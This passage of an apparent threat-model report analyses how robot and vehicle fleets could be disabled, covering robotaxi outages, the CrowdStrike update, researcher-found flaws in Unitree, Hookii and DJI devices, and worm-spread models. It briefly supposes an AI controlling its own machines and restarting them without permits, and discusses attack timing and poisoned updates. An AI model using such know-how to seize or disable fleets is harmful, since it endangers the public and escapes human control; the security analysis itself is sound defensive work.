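Chinese media put the number of stalled cars at more than 100. Singh reports in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* that Wuhan had over 1,000 fully driverless Apollo Go vehicles, so roughly a tenth of the fleet failed. The failure rate among cars on the road that evening may have been much higher, because some of the fleet was presumably parked or charging.

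*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes a passenger whose car stopped on an elevated ring road. The doors opened, but he stayed inside because traffic was passing close by, and a 20-minute journey took nearly two hours. About half an hour after the stop, an automated message in the car gave the cause as a "network issue". *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that another passenger pressed the emergency button several times, but the system hung up each time, and that he called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered.

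Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with the operator's servers than suffered a fault in their driving software. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), published a hundred days after the stoppage, presents the loss of contact as fact and says it triggered a "minimal risk" strategy that made the cars stop where they were. It names no official source for this. The strategy is a safe state of the kind described earlier, though a traffic lane is a poor place to stop.

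A city transport official said on 2 April that the investigation's findings would be made public. On 5 September, FintecDaily reported that Apollo Go had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed. Zhu's explanation fits the messages that passengers received, but it remains unconfirmed. The police statement and the press accounts do not mention an attack.

The effects of the stoppage lasted much longer than the fault. Apollo Go suspended its service throughout Wuhan the next day. In April, Chinese regulators stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars, which prevented other companies from adding vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Regulators gradually resumed issuing them after a safety review ended in late June, according to Infobae's *China vuelve a conceder permisos para 'robotaxis' tras incidente en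 Wuhan* (2026). Apollo Go cars did not return to Wuhan until early August, and then only to some outer districts. In one of these, customers could order a car but waited a long time without getting one.

That changes the earlier calculation about downtime, in which a hacked machine came back after 3 days and a destroyed one took 60 days to replace. Wuhan's cars were out of service for about 120 days, so by that measure stopping a car would have caused more downtime than destroying it. But most of the delay happened because the company and its regulators were cautious. An army at war would probably restart its drones as soon as they could fly, and an AI in control of its own machines wouldn't have to wait for a permit.

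### Faulty updates and cloud failures

The cars in San Francisco and Wuhan stopped because they lacked an answer, a connection or both. The largest accidental shutdown of recent years happened because an update service, working as designed, delivered a faulty file.

CrowdStrike, a US security company, makes a program that monitors Windows computers for signs of intrusion. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a small file of new detection rules. One rule referred to a 21st input value, but the program had supplied only 20. The program read past the end of the list, and because it ran in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had by then reached about 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows computers, though the share was far higher among the large organisations that buy such software.

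Withdrawing the file did not restore the computers that had already crashed. Many crashed again each time they started, before they could download a correction, so technicians had to delete the file by hand. CrowdStrike said six days later that more than 97% of its Windows installations were running again. Delta Air Lines' aircraft had no fault, but the airline cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days because it could not quickly restore the systems that assigned crews to flights.

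A faulty update could do the same to robots, and staff would then have to repair each one by hand, as they would after a firmware attack. The update would probably miss robots that were switched off or offline during those 78 minutes. Many companies also send updates to a few machines first, which limits the damage if someone notices the fault in time.

Cloud failures usually do less harm to the device itself. On 20 October 2025 Amazon Web Services, which rents computing to other companies, had a major outage at its data centres in Northern Virginia. Two automated programs that maintained the network address of a database service interfered with each other and left the address blank, so other computers could not find the database. Amazon restored the address within about three hours, but knock-on failures lasted into the afternoon.

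Ring doorbells stopped working properly, and so did some Eight Sleep mattress covers, which heat, cool and tilt a bed through a cloud service. Some owners reported beds that got stuck in a raised position or grew too hot. The beds failed because their controls depended on a server hundreds or thousands of miles away, not because anything in them had broken. Eight Sleep responded by adding control over Bluetooth, a short-range radio link. Some Amazon warehouse workers reported that managers had told them to wait in break rooms while internal systems were down, though this does not show whether the robots stopped too.

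Many unrelated companies rent from the same cloud provider, so one failure can affect machines that have different makers and share no code. This is a separate problem from the software monoculture that Geer and colleagues described. However, to cause such a failure, an attacker would have to break into or overwhelm one of the best-defended companies in the world.

### From accidents to attacks

In the cost formula, accidents are evidence about q, the share of the fleet that stops, and about how long the machines stay stopped. They provide almost no evidence about F, the cost of getting in. CrowdStrike already had permission to change software on its customers' computers, which an outsider would first have to obtain, and the power cut in San Francisco happened without anyone breaking into a computer.

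An attacker could do more damage than an accident by choosing the busiest hour, hitting the backup servers along with the main ones, and attacking again after the repair. Waymo's new blackout setting should work in the next power cut, but someone who knew about it could look for another situation that makes the cars ask for help. The accidents may also make the danger look greater than it is, because journalists report the outages that stop a fleet and rarely hear of those that the machines keep working through. These accidents are evidence that a fleet can be disabled, but none of them gave anyone control of the machines, so they aren't evidence that a fleet can be hijacked.

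The Wuhan case shows how much the break-even point depends on the owner's reaction. With the invented costs used earlier, and q at 0.1 for the cars that stopped that night, an attack would break even at about 4,080 machines, roughly four times the size of the Wuhan fleet. But Apollo Go then withdrew the rest of its cars, which raised q to nearly 1 and would lower the break-even point to about 400. An attacker could expect the lower figure only if the owner would rather suspend the whole service than risk another failure.

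## What weaknesses have researchers found in real robot and vehicle fleets?

Security researchers provide some evidence about F, the cost of getting in, that the accidents in San Francisco and Wuhan could not. They typically buy a robot, look for a way into it and then follow its connections to the maker's servers. They usually stop before interfering with other people's machines, for legal and safety reasons, so their work is better evidence of how many machines an attacker could reach than of what would happen to them.

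### From one lawnmower to 267

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026) tested a robot lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton and a window-cleaning robot. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, a Spanish company that sells robot security. The team used the company's AI agent, CAI, to look for flaws while a person supervised it.

The lawnmower, a Hookii Neomow, had a debugging service that accepted connections from the local network without a password. This gave the researchers complete control of the mower's computer, where they found the login details that every Hookii mower used for the company's message server. They then logged in to the server's management page with its default password, listed 267 connected robots, and confirmed that they could send commands to any of them.

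The researchers do not report moving or stopping anyone else's mower, and human operators intervened for safety when tests extended to the makers' cloud servers. There is therefore strong evidence that the researchers could reach the fleet, but the physical effect on it is inferred. The fleet probably has more than 267 mowers, because any that were switched off would not have been on the list.

Owners could have done little about this. Each mower also has its own mobile connection, which bypasses the home network, and Hookii documents no way to turn it off. The researchers also found that an outside computer had stayed connected to the message server for 49 days and downloaded about 725 megabytes. They do not identify the computer's owner, who may have been an employee, a contractor or an intruder.

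An attacker could also start by buying one mower. Suppose the mower and the labour cost $5,000, instead of the $2 million assumed earlier for F, while q stays at 0.4 and m at $10. If disabling a machine by force still costs $5,000, qc − m is $1,990, and the network attack would be cheaper for any fleet of three or more ($5,000 / $1,990 ≈ 2.5). But $5,000 is far too high for a lawnmower. At $50 each, qc − m falls to $10 and the break-even point rises to 500 machines, although nobody could travel to hundreds of scattered gardens for $50 a visit.

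### Thirty-eight flaws in seven hours

The other two products had similar problems at close range. The Hypershell X exoskeleton, a motorised frame that helps its wearer walk, and the HOBOT S7 Pro window cleaner both accept Bluetooth connections from anyone nearby. The researchers found 177 commands for the exoskeleton, some of which control its motors. On the window cleaner they ran 16 commands without logging in, including movement and a factory reset. They infer that someone within about 70 metres could switch off the suction while the robot is on a window. They do not report trying this, and the distance comes from a radio module's data sheet.

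Neither product checks new firmware for a digital signature, which proves who made a piece of software. Hypershell told the researchers that it was not pursuing reports of vulnerabilities.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues count 38 flaws in the three products and rate 30 of them high or critical. Their appendix supports only 32, which is still a lot for three products. Of the other six entries, two concern privacy law, and two come from reading code and have no working attack. For the fifth, the researchers assumed that a debugging port was open because the chip normally ships that way. They saw the sixth flaw once but could not reproduce it.

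According to the abstract, finding these flaws would previously have taken months, but the comparison in the paper itself is between about 7 hours with the AI tool and an estimated 33 hours for human experts. The researchers acknowledge that this was not a controlled measurement. They did not have matched teams test the same robots with and without AI, and people guided the AI throughout. An independent human team did test the exoskeleton and got similar results in about 5 hours.

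Alias Robotics also has a commercial interest in the result, because it makes the AI tool and sells the kind of protection the paper recommends. The reported flaws are easier to trust than the claimed time saving, because most come with a working demonstration.

### Seven thousand vacuum cleaners

A case from outside the security industry gives the claim about AI tools some independent support. Sammy Azdoufal, who leads AI strategy at a holiday-rental company, wanted to drive his DJI Romo robot vacuum with a game controller. He used Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, to work out how the vacuum communicated with the servers of DJI, a Chinese drone maker. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries.

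Azdoufal had logged in with his own vacuum's digital key. DJI's message server checked that the key was genuine but not which vacuums it covered, so he could read messages from all of them. DroneXL (2026) explains that the encrypted connection DJI pointed to did not prevent this, because encryption protects messages on their way to the server and Azdoufal was reading them as a logged-in customer.

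*The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*, an article from the technology site The Verge that Digitpatrox reposted, describes a live demonstration Azdoufal gave to a Verge reporter. In nine minutes, his laptop listed 6,700 devices and collected over 100,000 messages. Using only a serial number, he found a vacuum that another Verge journalist had been reviewing. He could see that it was cleaning the living room with 80% of its battery left, and he produced an accurate floor plan of the home.

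Azdoufal could not drive that vacuum or look through its camera because DJI had already blocked those functions. He says he had tested them earlier with a friend. Popular Science's title, *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*, goes further than the demonstration. The reporter saw him read data from thousands of vacuums but did not see him steer other people's.

DJI says it found the flaw itself in late January 2026 and fixed it with updates on 8 and 10 February. The first update missed some servers. About half an hour before the demonstration, DJI told The Verge that it had already resolved the issue. DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* reports no evidence that anyone misused customers' data. The company was slightly less definite when it told The Verge that nearly all the activity came from researchers, "with only a handful of potential exceptions".

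Other flaws took longer to fix, and DroneXL reported on 17 February that at least one was still open. In March, DroneXL's *Sammy Hacked 7,000 ROMO Vacuums. DJI Paid Him* (2026) reported that DJI had fixed a flaw that let users view their camera feed without its PIN, and had promised a broader upgrade within a month. DJI had also paid a $30,000 reward for one discovery. The Romo held three security certificates, but these evidently did not guarantee that the servers behind it were safe.

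A shared server can speed up repairs as well as attacks. The main flaw was on DJI's servers, so the company could fix it for every vacuum without asking owners to do anything.

Some people exploit such flaws instead of reporting them. According to The Verge's article, hackers took over vacuums made by Ecovacs, another Chinese company, in 2024 and used them to chase pets and shout racist slurs. Their purpose seems to have been harassment rather than disabling a fleet.

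### Robots that could infect each other

The best-known flaws in humanoid robots are in those made by Unitree, a Chinese company. An attacker must be nearby to exploit them, at least at first. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports that researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed an attack called UniPwn on 20 September 2025. It works on Unitree's G1 and H1 humanoids and its four-legged Go2 and B2.

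Unitree robots have a weakness in the Bluetooth link that owners use to connect a new robot to Wi-Fi. All the robots have the same encryption keys, so anyone who knows them can pass as an authorised user. The software also fails to check the network details it receives, so an attacker can use them to insert commands that run with full control of the system. MITRE (2025), which maintains the public catalogue of software flaws, records that all Unitree models use firmware derived from the same code. This is a small example of the monoculture problem, since one flaw affects both two-legged and four-legged robots.

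The example that Makris and Finisterre published only restarts the robot. They also said that an infected robot could find others in Bluetooth range and take them over automatically, which would make the attack a worm. CISA's assessment in the catalogue entry is more cautious, rating the attack a proof of concept that attackers could not automate. Spread between robots was therefore plausible in 2025, but the published example did not demonstrate it.

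The researchers had first contacted Unitree in May 2025, and the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September it announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. The catalogue lists G1 firmware up to version 1.4.4 as vulnerable, which suggests that later versions fixed the flaw. But Makris warned that an attacker could stop a robot from installing new firmware, so a fix might never reach robots that were already infected.

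Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, nevertheless call the G1's security the most mature they have seen in a commercial robot. In comparing it with the rest of the industry, they also say the G1 has no built-in secrets, which contradicts their account of the shared keys. If their ranking is right, many other robots are probably easier to break into.

#### The G1 flaws of August 2026

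In August 2026 Olivier Laflamme, one of the researchers in the lawnmower study, disclosed two more flaws in the G1 EDU, a version of the same humanoid. According to Xakep's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026), they affect firmware versions 1.4.5 to 1.5.2, starting just after the last version on UniPwn's list. He reproduced them on four robots. Either flaw can give an attacker full control of the computer that runs the motors, camera and speakers.

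One attack comes over a network, and the other starts over Bluetooth. For the Bluetooth attack, an attacker had to be near the robot and have that robot's digital key, which they could get because Unitree's cloud service didn't check whether the person requesting it owned the robot.

Laflamme also showed that an infected G1 could attack another one automatically, but he tested this on only two robots in the same room. His test doesn't show how far or how fast the attack would spread among many robots, which the next section discusses. Neither MITRE's record of UniPwn nor the press coverage of the two disclosures describes any spread outside a test, but some could have gone unnoticed, since few owners would know how to check a robot for infection.

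Unitree fixed the cloud service in July 2026, so an attacker now needs a key obtained earlier or access to an account linked to the robot. Laflamme said Unitree had also prepared most of the fixes for the robots themselves, but The Hacker News reported on 28 August that it could not verify which firmware version, if any, contained them (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026).

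*Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Laflamme spent about three months on the G1. The lawnmower study reports seven hours for three simpler products. The figures aren't directly comparable because the seven hours cover only active analysis, but they suggest that the effort needed to find a way in still varies enormously between robots.

OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) describes a later critical flaw in Unitree's four-legged Go2, published on 24 October 2026, and reports no known attacks that use it. Like UniPwn, the flaw lets an attacker inject commands into the robot's operating system, so Unitree had not eliminated this type of mistake a year after the first disclosure.

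An attack over Bluetooth can reach only robots close to the attacker or to another infected robot. But according to a talk abstract published by the CCC, a German hackers' association, researchers used a flaw in cloud management to remotely take over any G1 connected to the internet. If that is correct, Unitree's humanoids had the same weakness as Hookii's lawnmowers.

### A Jeep and a website for car dealers

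In July 2015 two American researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, took over a Jeep Cherokee from miles away while a journalist from Wired magazine drove it along a highway. They disabled the transmission, so pressing the accelerator no longer moved the car. In other tests they disabled the brakes at low speed and turned the steering wheel, though they could control the steering only when the car was in reverse.

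Researchers got into a car's computers through its entertainment system, which had a mobile connection and accepted commands without a password. They then replaced the firmware on a chip that linked this system to the car's internal network. The chip accepted the new firmware because it did not check for a signature.

Miller and Valasek demonstrated the attack on their own car. From scans of the mobile network, they estimated that up to 471,000 vehicles had the flaw. They noted that a worm could have spread between vehicles, but they did not build one. Fiat Chrysler, the maker, recalled about 1.4 million vehicles with the affected equipment. Owners had to install the fix from a USB stick or visit a dealer, but the mobile operator, Sprint, blocked the attack's route on its own network within days of the disclosure.

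A newer case affected many more cars but gave much less control over each one. In June 2024 the security researcher Sam Curry and three colleagues found that a Kia website for dealers did not properly check that its users were dealers. With only a licence plate, they could add themselves to the owner's account in about 30 seconds. They could then locate the car, lock or unlock it, sound the horn and start or stop the engine remotely, as an owner can with Kia's phone app. The flaw affected millions of cars, most of those Kia had made since 2013.

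The commands exposed by the Kia flaw do not include steering or braking, so the researchers could not have driven the cars remotely. Kia fixed the website in August 2024, before the researchers published their findings, and told them that nobody had used the flaw maliciously. Interfering with the Jeep's driving took long study of a single model, whereas the Kia flaw exposed millions of cars to a few simple commands. To disable a fleet, an attacker would need access as broad as the Kia flaw gave and at least one command that stops a car on the road.

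### The same few mistakes

The products are very different, but the mistakes behind these flaws are similar.

| Mistake | Where researchers found it | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Same password or key across the fleet | Hookii's message server, Unitree's Bluetooth setup | Work on one robot opens the others |
| No check on who is connecting | Hookii's debugging service, Hypershell and HOBOT over Bluetooth, the Jeep's mobile connection | Entry without a password |
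| No proper check on what a user may access | DJI's message server, Unitree's cloud service, Kia's dealer website | One account reaches many machines |
| No signature check on new firmware | Hypershell, HOBOT, a chip in the Jeep | Control that can survive a restart |
| Text from outside runs as a command | Unitree's UniPwn flaw in 2025, the Go2 flaw in October 2026 | Full control of the robot |

In the cost formula, a shared password or a poorly secured server reduces m, the extra cost for each machine, almost to zero. The other mistakes mainly reduce F. Only the missing signature check has much effect on how long the damage lasts, because an attacker who can replace firmware may be able to keep the owner from restoring the original.

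Most of these mistakes are basic, and makers already know how to avoid them. This fits Slayton's argument that attackers succeed mainly because defenders manage their systems badly. If she is right, a low F reflects how these companies built their products, and F could rise quickly once they take more care. Unitree's record gives reason to doubt this, since new flaws appeared after the company announced fixes for the old ones.

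### How typical are these robots?

Published findings come from a biased sample of robots. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree because its robots are available and affordable. The three products in the lawnmower study all came from manufacturers in China and Taiwan, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues accept that three robots cannot represent the whole consumer market. Researchers also rarely write about robots in which they find no weaknesses.

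South Korean government agencies tested robot vacuums in 2025. According to The Verge, the agencies reported flaws that could expose camera footage or photos in vacuums from Dreame, Ecovacs and Narwal. Samsung's and LG's vacuums received high marks, and one from Roborock did fine. Six brands are too few to reliably estimate what percentage of home robots are vulnerable, but the results suggest that not all are as exposed as Hookii's lawnmower.

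Commercial fleets are harder to judge because researchers cannot easily buy a Waymo robotaxi or one of Serve's delivery robots and take it apart, as they can with a vacuum cleaner. A shortage of published flaws in those machines could reflect better security or less outside testing. Fleet operators have stronger reasons to protect their machines than the maker of a cheap gadget does, since they can lose their service after one stoppage, as Apollo Go did in Wuhan.

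Robots that are expensive or come from military suppliers can also have poor security. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports an open administration panel on a robot dog from Ghost Robotics, whose machines the US Air Force has used in exercises. The same article describes Shark vacuum cleaners that could command each other, and says that only some of the flaws it covers have fixes.

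## How fast can malicious code spread from one machine to the next?

An operator has time to find and fix the flaw if a worm takes a month to cross a fleet, but nobody can react if it takes ten minutes. Speed therefore affects q, the share of the fleet that an attack disables. Laflamme's test involved only two Unitree robots, too few to measure how an outbreak grows. The best measurements come from two worms that spread between ordinary computers in the early 2000s, and a simple model of disease epidemics fits both fairly well.

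### The epidemic model

Early in an outbreak, a worm spreads exponentially because nearly every vulnerable machine is still uninfected and each infected machine finds new targets at a steady rate. Later, more and more attempts reach machines that already have the worm, so growth slows until hardly any vulnerable machines are left to infect.

The same idea as an equation is

dI/dt = kI(1 − I/N).

I is the number of infected machines, and dI/dt is the number of new infections per hour. N is the number of machines the worm can infect, not the whole fleet as in the cost formula. The early growth rate, k, is the number of machines that one infected machine infects per hour while almost all the others are clean. The bracket is the share of the N machines that are still clean. While that share is close to 1, the number of infected machines doubles about every 0.69/k hours (0.69 is the natural logarithm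 of 2). Once half the machines are infected, half of all attempts are wasted on machines that are already infected.

Suppose a worm starts on one robot in a fleet of 2,000 that all have the flaw it exploits, and k is 1 per hour, meaning each infected robot initially infects about one other per hour. The worm reaches half the fleet after about 7.6 hours and 90% after 9.8 hours. If the operator stops the spread after two hours, only about 7 robots are infected, but after eight hours about 1,200 are. In a fleet ten times as large, the worm would take only 2.3 hours longer to reach the same percentages, because the number of infected robots would have to double just over three more times.

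The growth rate k is the number of machines that an infected machine tries to infect per hour, multiplied by the share of those that have the flaw. With ten attempts an hour and the flaw in one machine out of ten, k is 1. If half the owners of flawed machines then fix them, k falls to 0.5 and each doubling takes twice as long. An outbreak is therefore faster as well as larger when most machines run the same flawed software.

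In *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) applied this model to a real worm and listed its simplifying assumptions. In the model, nobody repairs a machine or switches it off during the outbreak, all infected machines work equally fast, and each picks its targets at random from the whole internet. The model also leaves out spread behind firewalls, which block unwanted connections.

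### Code Red

The Code Red worm attacked Microsoft's web-server software in July 2001, about three weeks after Microsoft released a fix. Its first version spread slowly because a programming mistake made every copy work through the same lists of addresses, so newly infected machines mostly tried addresses that others had already tried.

A corrected version of the Code Red worm appeared on 19 July 2001. In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and Brown report that it infected more than 359,000 addresses in under 14 hours. They monitored large blocks of unused internet addresses, which ordinary users have no reason to contact, and counted a computer as infected only if it tried to contact at least two of those addresses. CAIDA (2001), the internet-measurement group behind the study, reports the same total and a peak of more than 2,000 new infections a minute.

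Moore and colleagues estimated a growth rate, k, of 1.6 per hour for the outbreak, while Staniford and colleagues got 1.8 from another site's records. These values imply that the number of infected computers doubled every 23 to 26 minutes. On the curve Moore and colleagues fitted, half the computers were infected about six hours after the team first noticed the new version. Growth had already slowed by midnight, when the worm stopped spreading, as its author had programmed it to.

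Some infected computers had the wrong date, which kept the worm alive until it became active again on 1 August. This time k was only about 0.7, from which Staniford and colleagues inferred that owners had fixed more than half of the vulnerable machines. But Moore and colleagues still counted about 275,000 infected addresses that day, only 23% fewer than in July. Computers that change address may be counted twice, though Moore and colleagues thought this a serious problem only over periods longer than a day. It is therefore unclear how many owners had installed the fix, but both k and the number of infected addresses fell, as the model predicts when fewer machines have the flaw.

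Code Red also sent an unusual request that crashed or restarted some routers, modems and printers, even though it could not infect them. A worm can therefore disable more machines than the N it can infect in the epidemic model.

### Slammer

The Slammer worm started spreading just before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, and that the worm reached over 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes. The researchers recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour, but the true number was higher because a mistake in the way Slammer chose addresses kept many copies from contacting the networks they were watching.

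The worm needs about 16.2 doublings to spread from one computer to 75,000. At 8.5 seconds each, that takes 138 seconds, or about 2.3 minutes, if growth never slows. With the bracket in the equation included to account for slowing growth, the worm reaches only half the computers in 2.3 minutes and 90% in about 2.7.

The real outbreak took longer because the worm clogged the networks it was using. An infected computer sent out copies as fast as its internet connection allowed, about 4,000 a second on average in the early phase. At that rate, all 75,000 computers together would have sent 300 million copies a second, but the measured peak, after about three minutes, was 55 million. The copies were competing for the same connections, and some networks shut down under the load. *Slammer Worm Dissection* (2003), a magazine article by the same researchers, shows one set of measurements closely matching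 the epidemic curve until the measurements suddenly level off.

The published figures are slightly inconsistent. The researchers put k at about 7 per minute, which gives a doubling time of 5.9 seconds, but they report 8.5. Their figure is roughly a minute divided by seven, which is the time one computer needs to infect one other, and it leaves out the infections that newly infected computers cause in the meantime. Their doubling time for Code Red, 37 minutes, is likewise an hour divided by 1.6. If 5.9 seconds is right, 16.2 doublings take only 1.6 minutes, and congestion delayed the outbreak more than the 8.5-second figure implies.

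Within an hour, many organisations were blocking Slammer's traffic, which was easy because little else used the same channel. This relieved the networks but did not limit the spread, because the worm had already infected almost every computer it could. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against worms this fast have to be automatic.

The Slammer worm contained no instructions to damage anything, but its network traffic disabled data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington, and some of Bank of America's cash machines. A similar worm in a robot operator's offices could cut the fleet off from its servers without infecting any robots.

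Moore and colleagues estimated that a worm as fast as Slammer could infect 20,000 machines in under an hour. Before Slammer, experts did not consider populations smaller than that very vulnerable to worms that pick addresses at random, because a random attempt would so rarely hit one of the machines. Scaled to a fleet of 2,000 robots, and ignoring congestion, the estimate implies that such a worm would reach half the fleet in about 58 minutes. This assumes every robot accepts connections from any computer on the internet and can send thousands of attempts a second, but a delivery robot on a mobile network would probably do neither.

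### Faster worms in theory

Staniford and colleagues had predicted worms of this speed about five months before Slammer. In their simulation of 300,000 vulnerable machines, the fastest worm infected nearly all of them in about 15 minutes. They also argued, without simulating it, that a worm could infect almost every vulnerable server on the internet in under 30 seconds. In a 2004 follow-up, quoted in Granneman's *The math behind Flash Worms*, Staniford, Paxson, Weaver and others simulated a worm that reached 95% of a million machines in 510 milliseconds. They called their earlier figure a gross overestimate of the time needed.

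The 30-second figure assumes that the attacker already has a list of nearly all the vulnerable machines, so the worm does not have to search for them. It also assumes that the first infected machines have fast connections and that copies of the worm do not interfere with each other. Staniford and colleagues admitted that such interference was hard to analyse, and congestion slowed Slammer a few months later. The 15-minute simulation also assumed that every machine could reach every other, which firewalls often prevent. The 2004 simulation used measured internet delays, but nobody has observed a real outbreak that fast.

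With robots, getting the list of machines to infect would be the hard part. The operator's message server has such a list, as Hookii's did for its lawnmowers, but an attacker who controlled that server could probably command the robots directly and would not need a worm.

A slow worm can also succeed if defenders do not notice it. Staniford and colleagues described a worm that hides in ordinary traffic and argued that it could take over more than 10 million computers. In the 2,000-robot example, the worm would infect most of the fleet within eight hours, but one nearly a hundred times slower could still do so if nobody noticed it for a month.

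### Robots that infect only their neighbours

A worm that spreads over Bluetooth, as the Unitree flaws might allow, has to wait until robots come near each other. Whether it spreads at all depends on how many others each infected robot infects before somebody cleans it:

new infections per robot = contacts per week × share vulnerable × weeks before cleaning.

Suppose each infected robot has 20 contacts a week, where a contact is an encounter close and long enough for the attack to work. If a tenth of the robots it meets are vulnerable and it is cleaned after half a week, it infects 20 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 1 other robot on average. The number of infected robots grows only if this average is above 1.

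If staff take a quarter of a week to clean each infected robot, it infects 0.5 others on average, and an outbreak that starts with one robot infects an average of two, including the first. If cleaning takes a whole week, each infected robot infects two others on average, and the tenth round of infections could include about 1,000 robots. Even then, about one outbreak in five would die out early by chance if contacts happen at random.

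A fleet with a single maker is more vulnerable. If every robot has the flaw, makes 20 contacts a week and stays infected for half a week, each infected robot will infect 10 others. Staff would have to clean each robot within about eight hours to reduce that to the threshold of one. They would also have to fix the flaw to prevent reinfection. Restarting a computer removed Code Red, but the worm often came back, sometimes while the owner was installing the fix.

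*The Opportunistic Transmission of Wireless Worms between Mobile Devices* (2008) expresses the threshold as a number of devices per unit of area. The threshold rises when owners clean devices faster, and falls when devices move faster or have a longer radio range. Suppose robots move constantly at one metre per second, infect every vulnerable robot that comes within five metres, and stay infected for half a week. The threshold is then about one vulnerable robot for every three square kilometres. A city with many delivery robots could easily exceed that. But real robots keep to certain streets and spend hours standing still, and an attack may take longer than the few seconds in which two robots pass each other.

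The paper's simulations of moving devices agreed well with a standard epidemic model, because movement keeps bringing infected and clean devices together. If robots stay put, the infection grows much more slowly, because only robots at the edge of the infected area have clean neighbours to infect. For example, if each infected robot on a large grid infects its four nearest neighbours in every round, starting from one infected robot, 841 are infected after 20 rounds, whereas doubling every round would give about a million.

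*Worm Epidemics in Wireless Adhoc Networks* (2007) compares the spread of malicious code between wireless devices to that of an airborne disease, and notes that a worm had already spread between smartphones over Bluetooth. There is less evidence for robots. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026), a survey of remotely controlled four-legged robots, reports that hacked Unitree robots attacked others nearby in a demonstration at the GEEKCon security event in 2025. The survey does not report how many robots were infected or how long it took.

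#### A map of who can infect whom

Sabouri models an outbreak as a network that links any two robots within Bluetooth range of each other or on the same computer network. In each short interval, an infected robot has a small chance of infecting each clean robot it is linked to. If that chance is 10% per second, a clean robot linked to three infected ones has a 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, chance of infection in the next second.

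The network model describes a real fleet better than an average of 20 contacts does. Robots that share a depot may all meet every night but never meet those in another city. An outbreak could then take over one depot and go no further until somebody moved an infected robot. But the network model leaves out cleaning, so it has no threshold, and given enough time the worm infects every robot that has a chain of links to the first one. The contact formula includes cleaning but treats all robots as equally likely to meet.

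Sabouri estimates the infection rate for the UniPwn attack at 0.1 to 0.5 per second, which would mean one new robot every 2 to 10 seconds for each infected neighbour. This estimate is doubtful because the example Makris and Finisterre published only restarted a robot. If it is even roughly right, a worm could spread through a crowded depot in minutes, and its speed through the whole fleet would depend almost entirely on how often robots from different depots meet.

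Sabouri proposes that defenders limit an outbreak to one additional robot within 30 seconds. To do this, they would have to detect an infection before it would normally spread and isolate the infected robot within 10 seconds of detection. These targets are slightly inconsistent, because at the lowest infection rate, defenders who used all the time allowed would take 20 seconds, long enough for one robot to infect about two neighbours.

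### One update for the whole fleet

Robots can get a malicious update directly from a server instead of from each other, so its speed depends on how often they check for updates and how many robots the server can supply at once. The table compares this speed with that of the two kinds of worm, using invented rates. It assumes that every robot has the flaw and is online, that nobody removes the malicious code, and that robots mix freely.

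| Route | Assumed speed | Half of 2,000 robots | 90% of 2,000 | 90% of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm over a network | One new infection per robot per hour at first | 7.6 hours | 9.8 hours | 12.1 hours |
| Worm between neighbours | 20 contacts per robot per week | 2.7 days | 3.4 days | 4.2 days |
| Poisoned update | Each robot checks for updates once an hour | 30 minutes | 54 minutes | 54 minutes |

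A worm spreads slowly at first because only a few robots are passing it on, whereas a malicious update sent from a server reaches robots at its full rate from the first minute. Updating a larger fleet takes no longer if the server can handle the traffic. An update also doesn't require a minimum level of contact between robots, so it can reach ones that never come near each other.

CrowdStrike's faulty file was an accident, but it gives an idea of how fast malicious code could spread. It reached about 8.5 million computers in 78 minutes, an average of roughly 109,000 a minute. Code Red infected about 2,000 a minute at its peak, and Slammer averaged several thousand a minute over its first ten minutes.

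How fast a poisoned update spreads depends mainly on how the maker rolls it out. If a maker with 2,000 robots sends each update to 1% of them and waits a day before sending it to more, a harmful update reaches only 20 robots before staff can stop it. This works only if the harm shows within the day and the attacker cannot change the schedule. An attacker who has captured the update server may be able to send the code to every robot at once.

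Robots may download maps as well as software from a shared source. Sabouri points out that one false landmark in a shared map could cause navigation errors in every robot that uses it. The survey also describes researchers who put malicious code into a software tool for securing robots. The tool could then steal the digital keys that developers created with it, so an attacker could compromise a robot maker before its robots left the factory.

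A central server can also help the operator stop a worm. With the rates in the table, an operator who notices a network worm after two hours, when about 7 robots have it, could send a fix to the other 1,993 within the next hour. By then at most about 20 robots would be infected, and staff could clean those by hand. But the operator needs to have a fix ready, and Unitree took about four months from the first report of UniPwn to complete most of its fix.

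## What did the largest virus outbreaks do, and how did they end?

The owner's loss depends on how fast malicious code spreads, what it does to the machines and how long repairs take. The major outbreaks since 1988 provide evidence on the last two, but they hit ordinary computers, cameras and routers rather than robots, and some of the best-known figures are little more than guesses.

### The Morris worm

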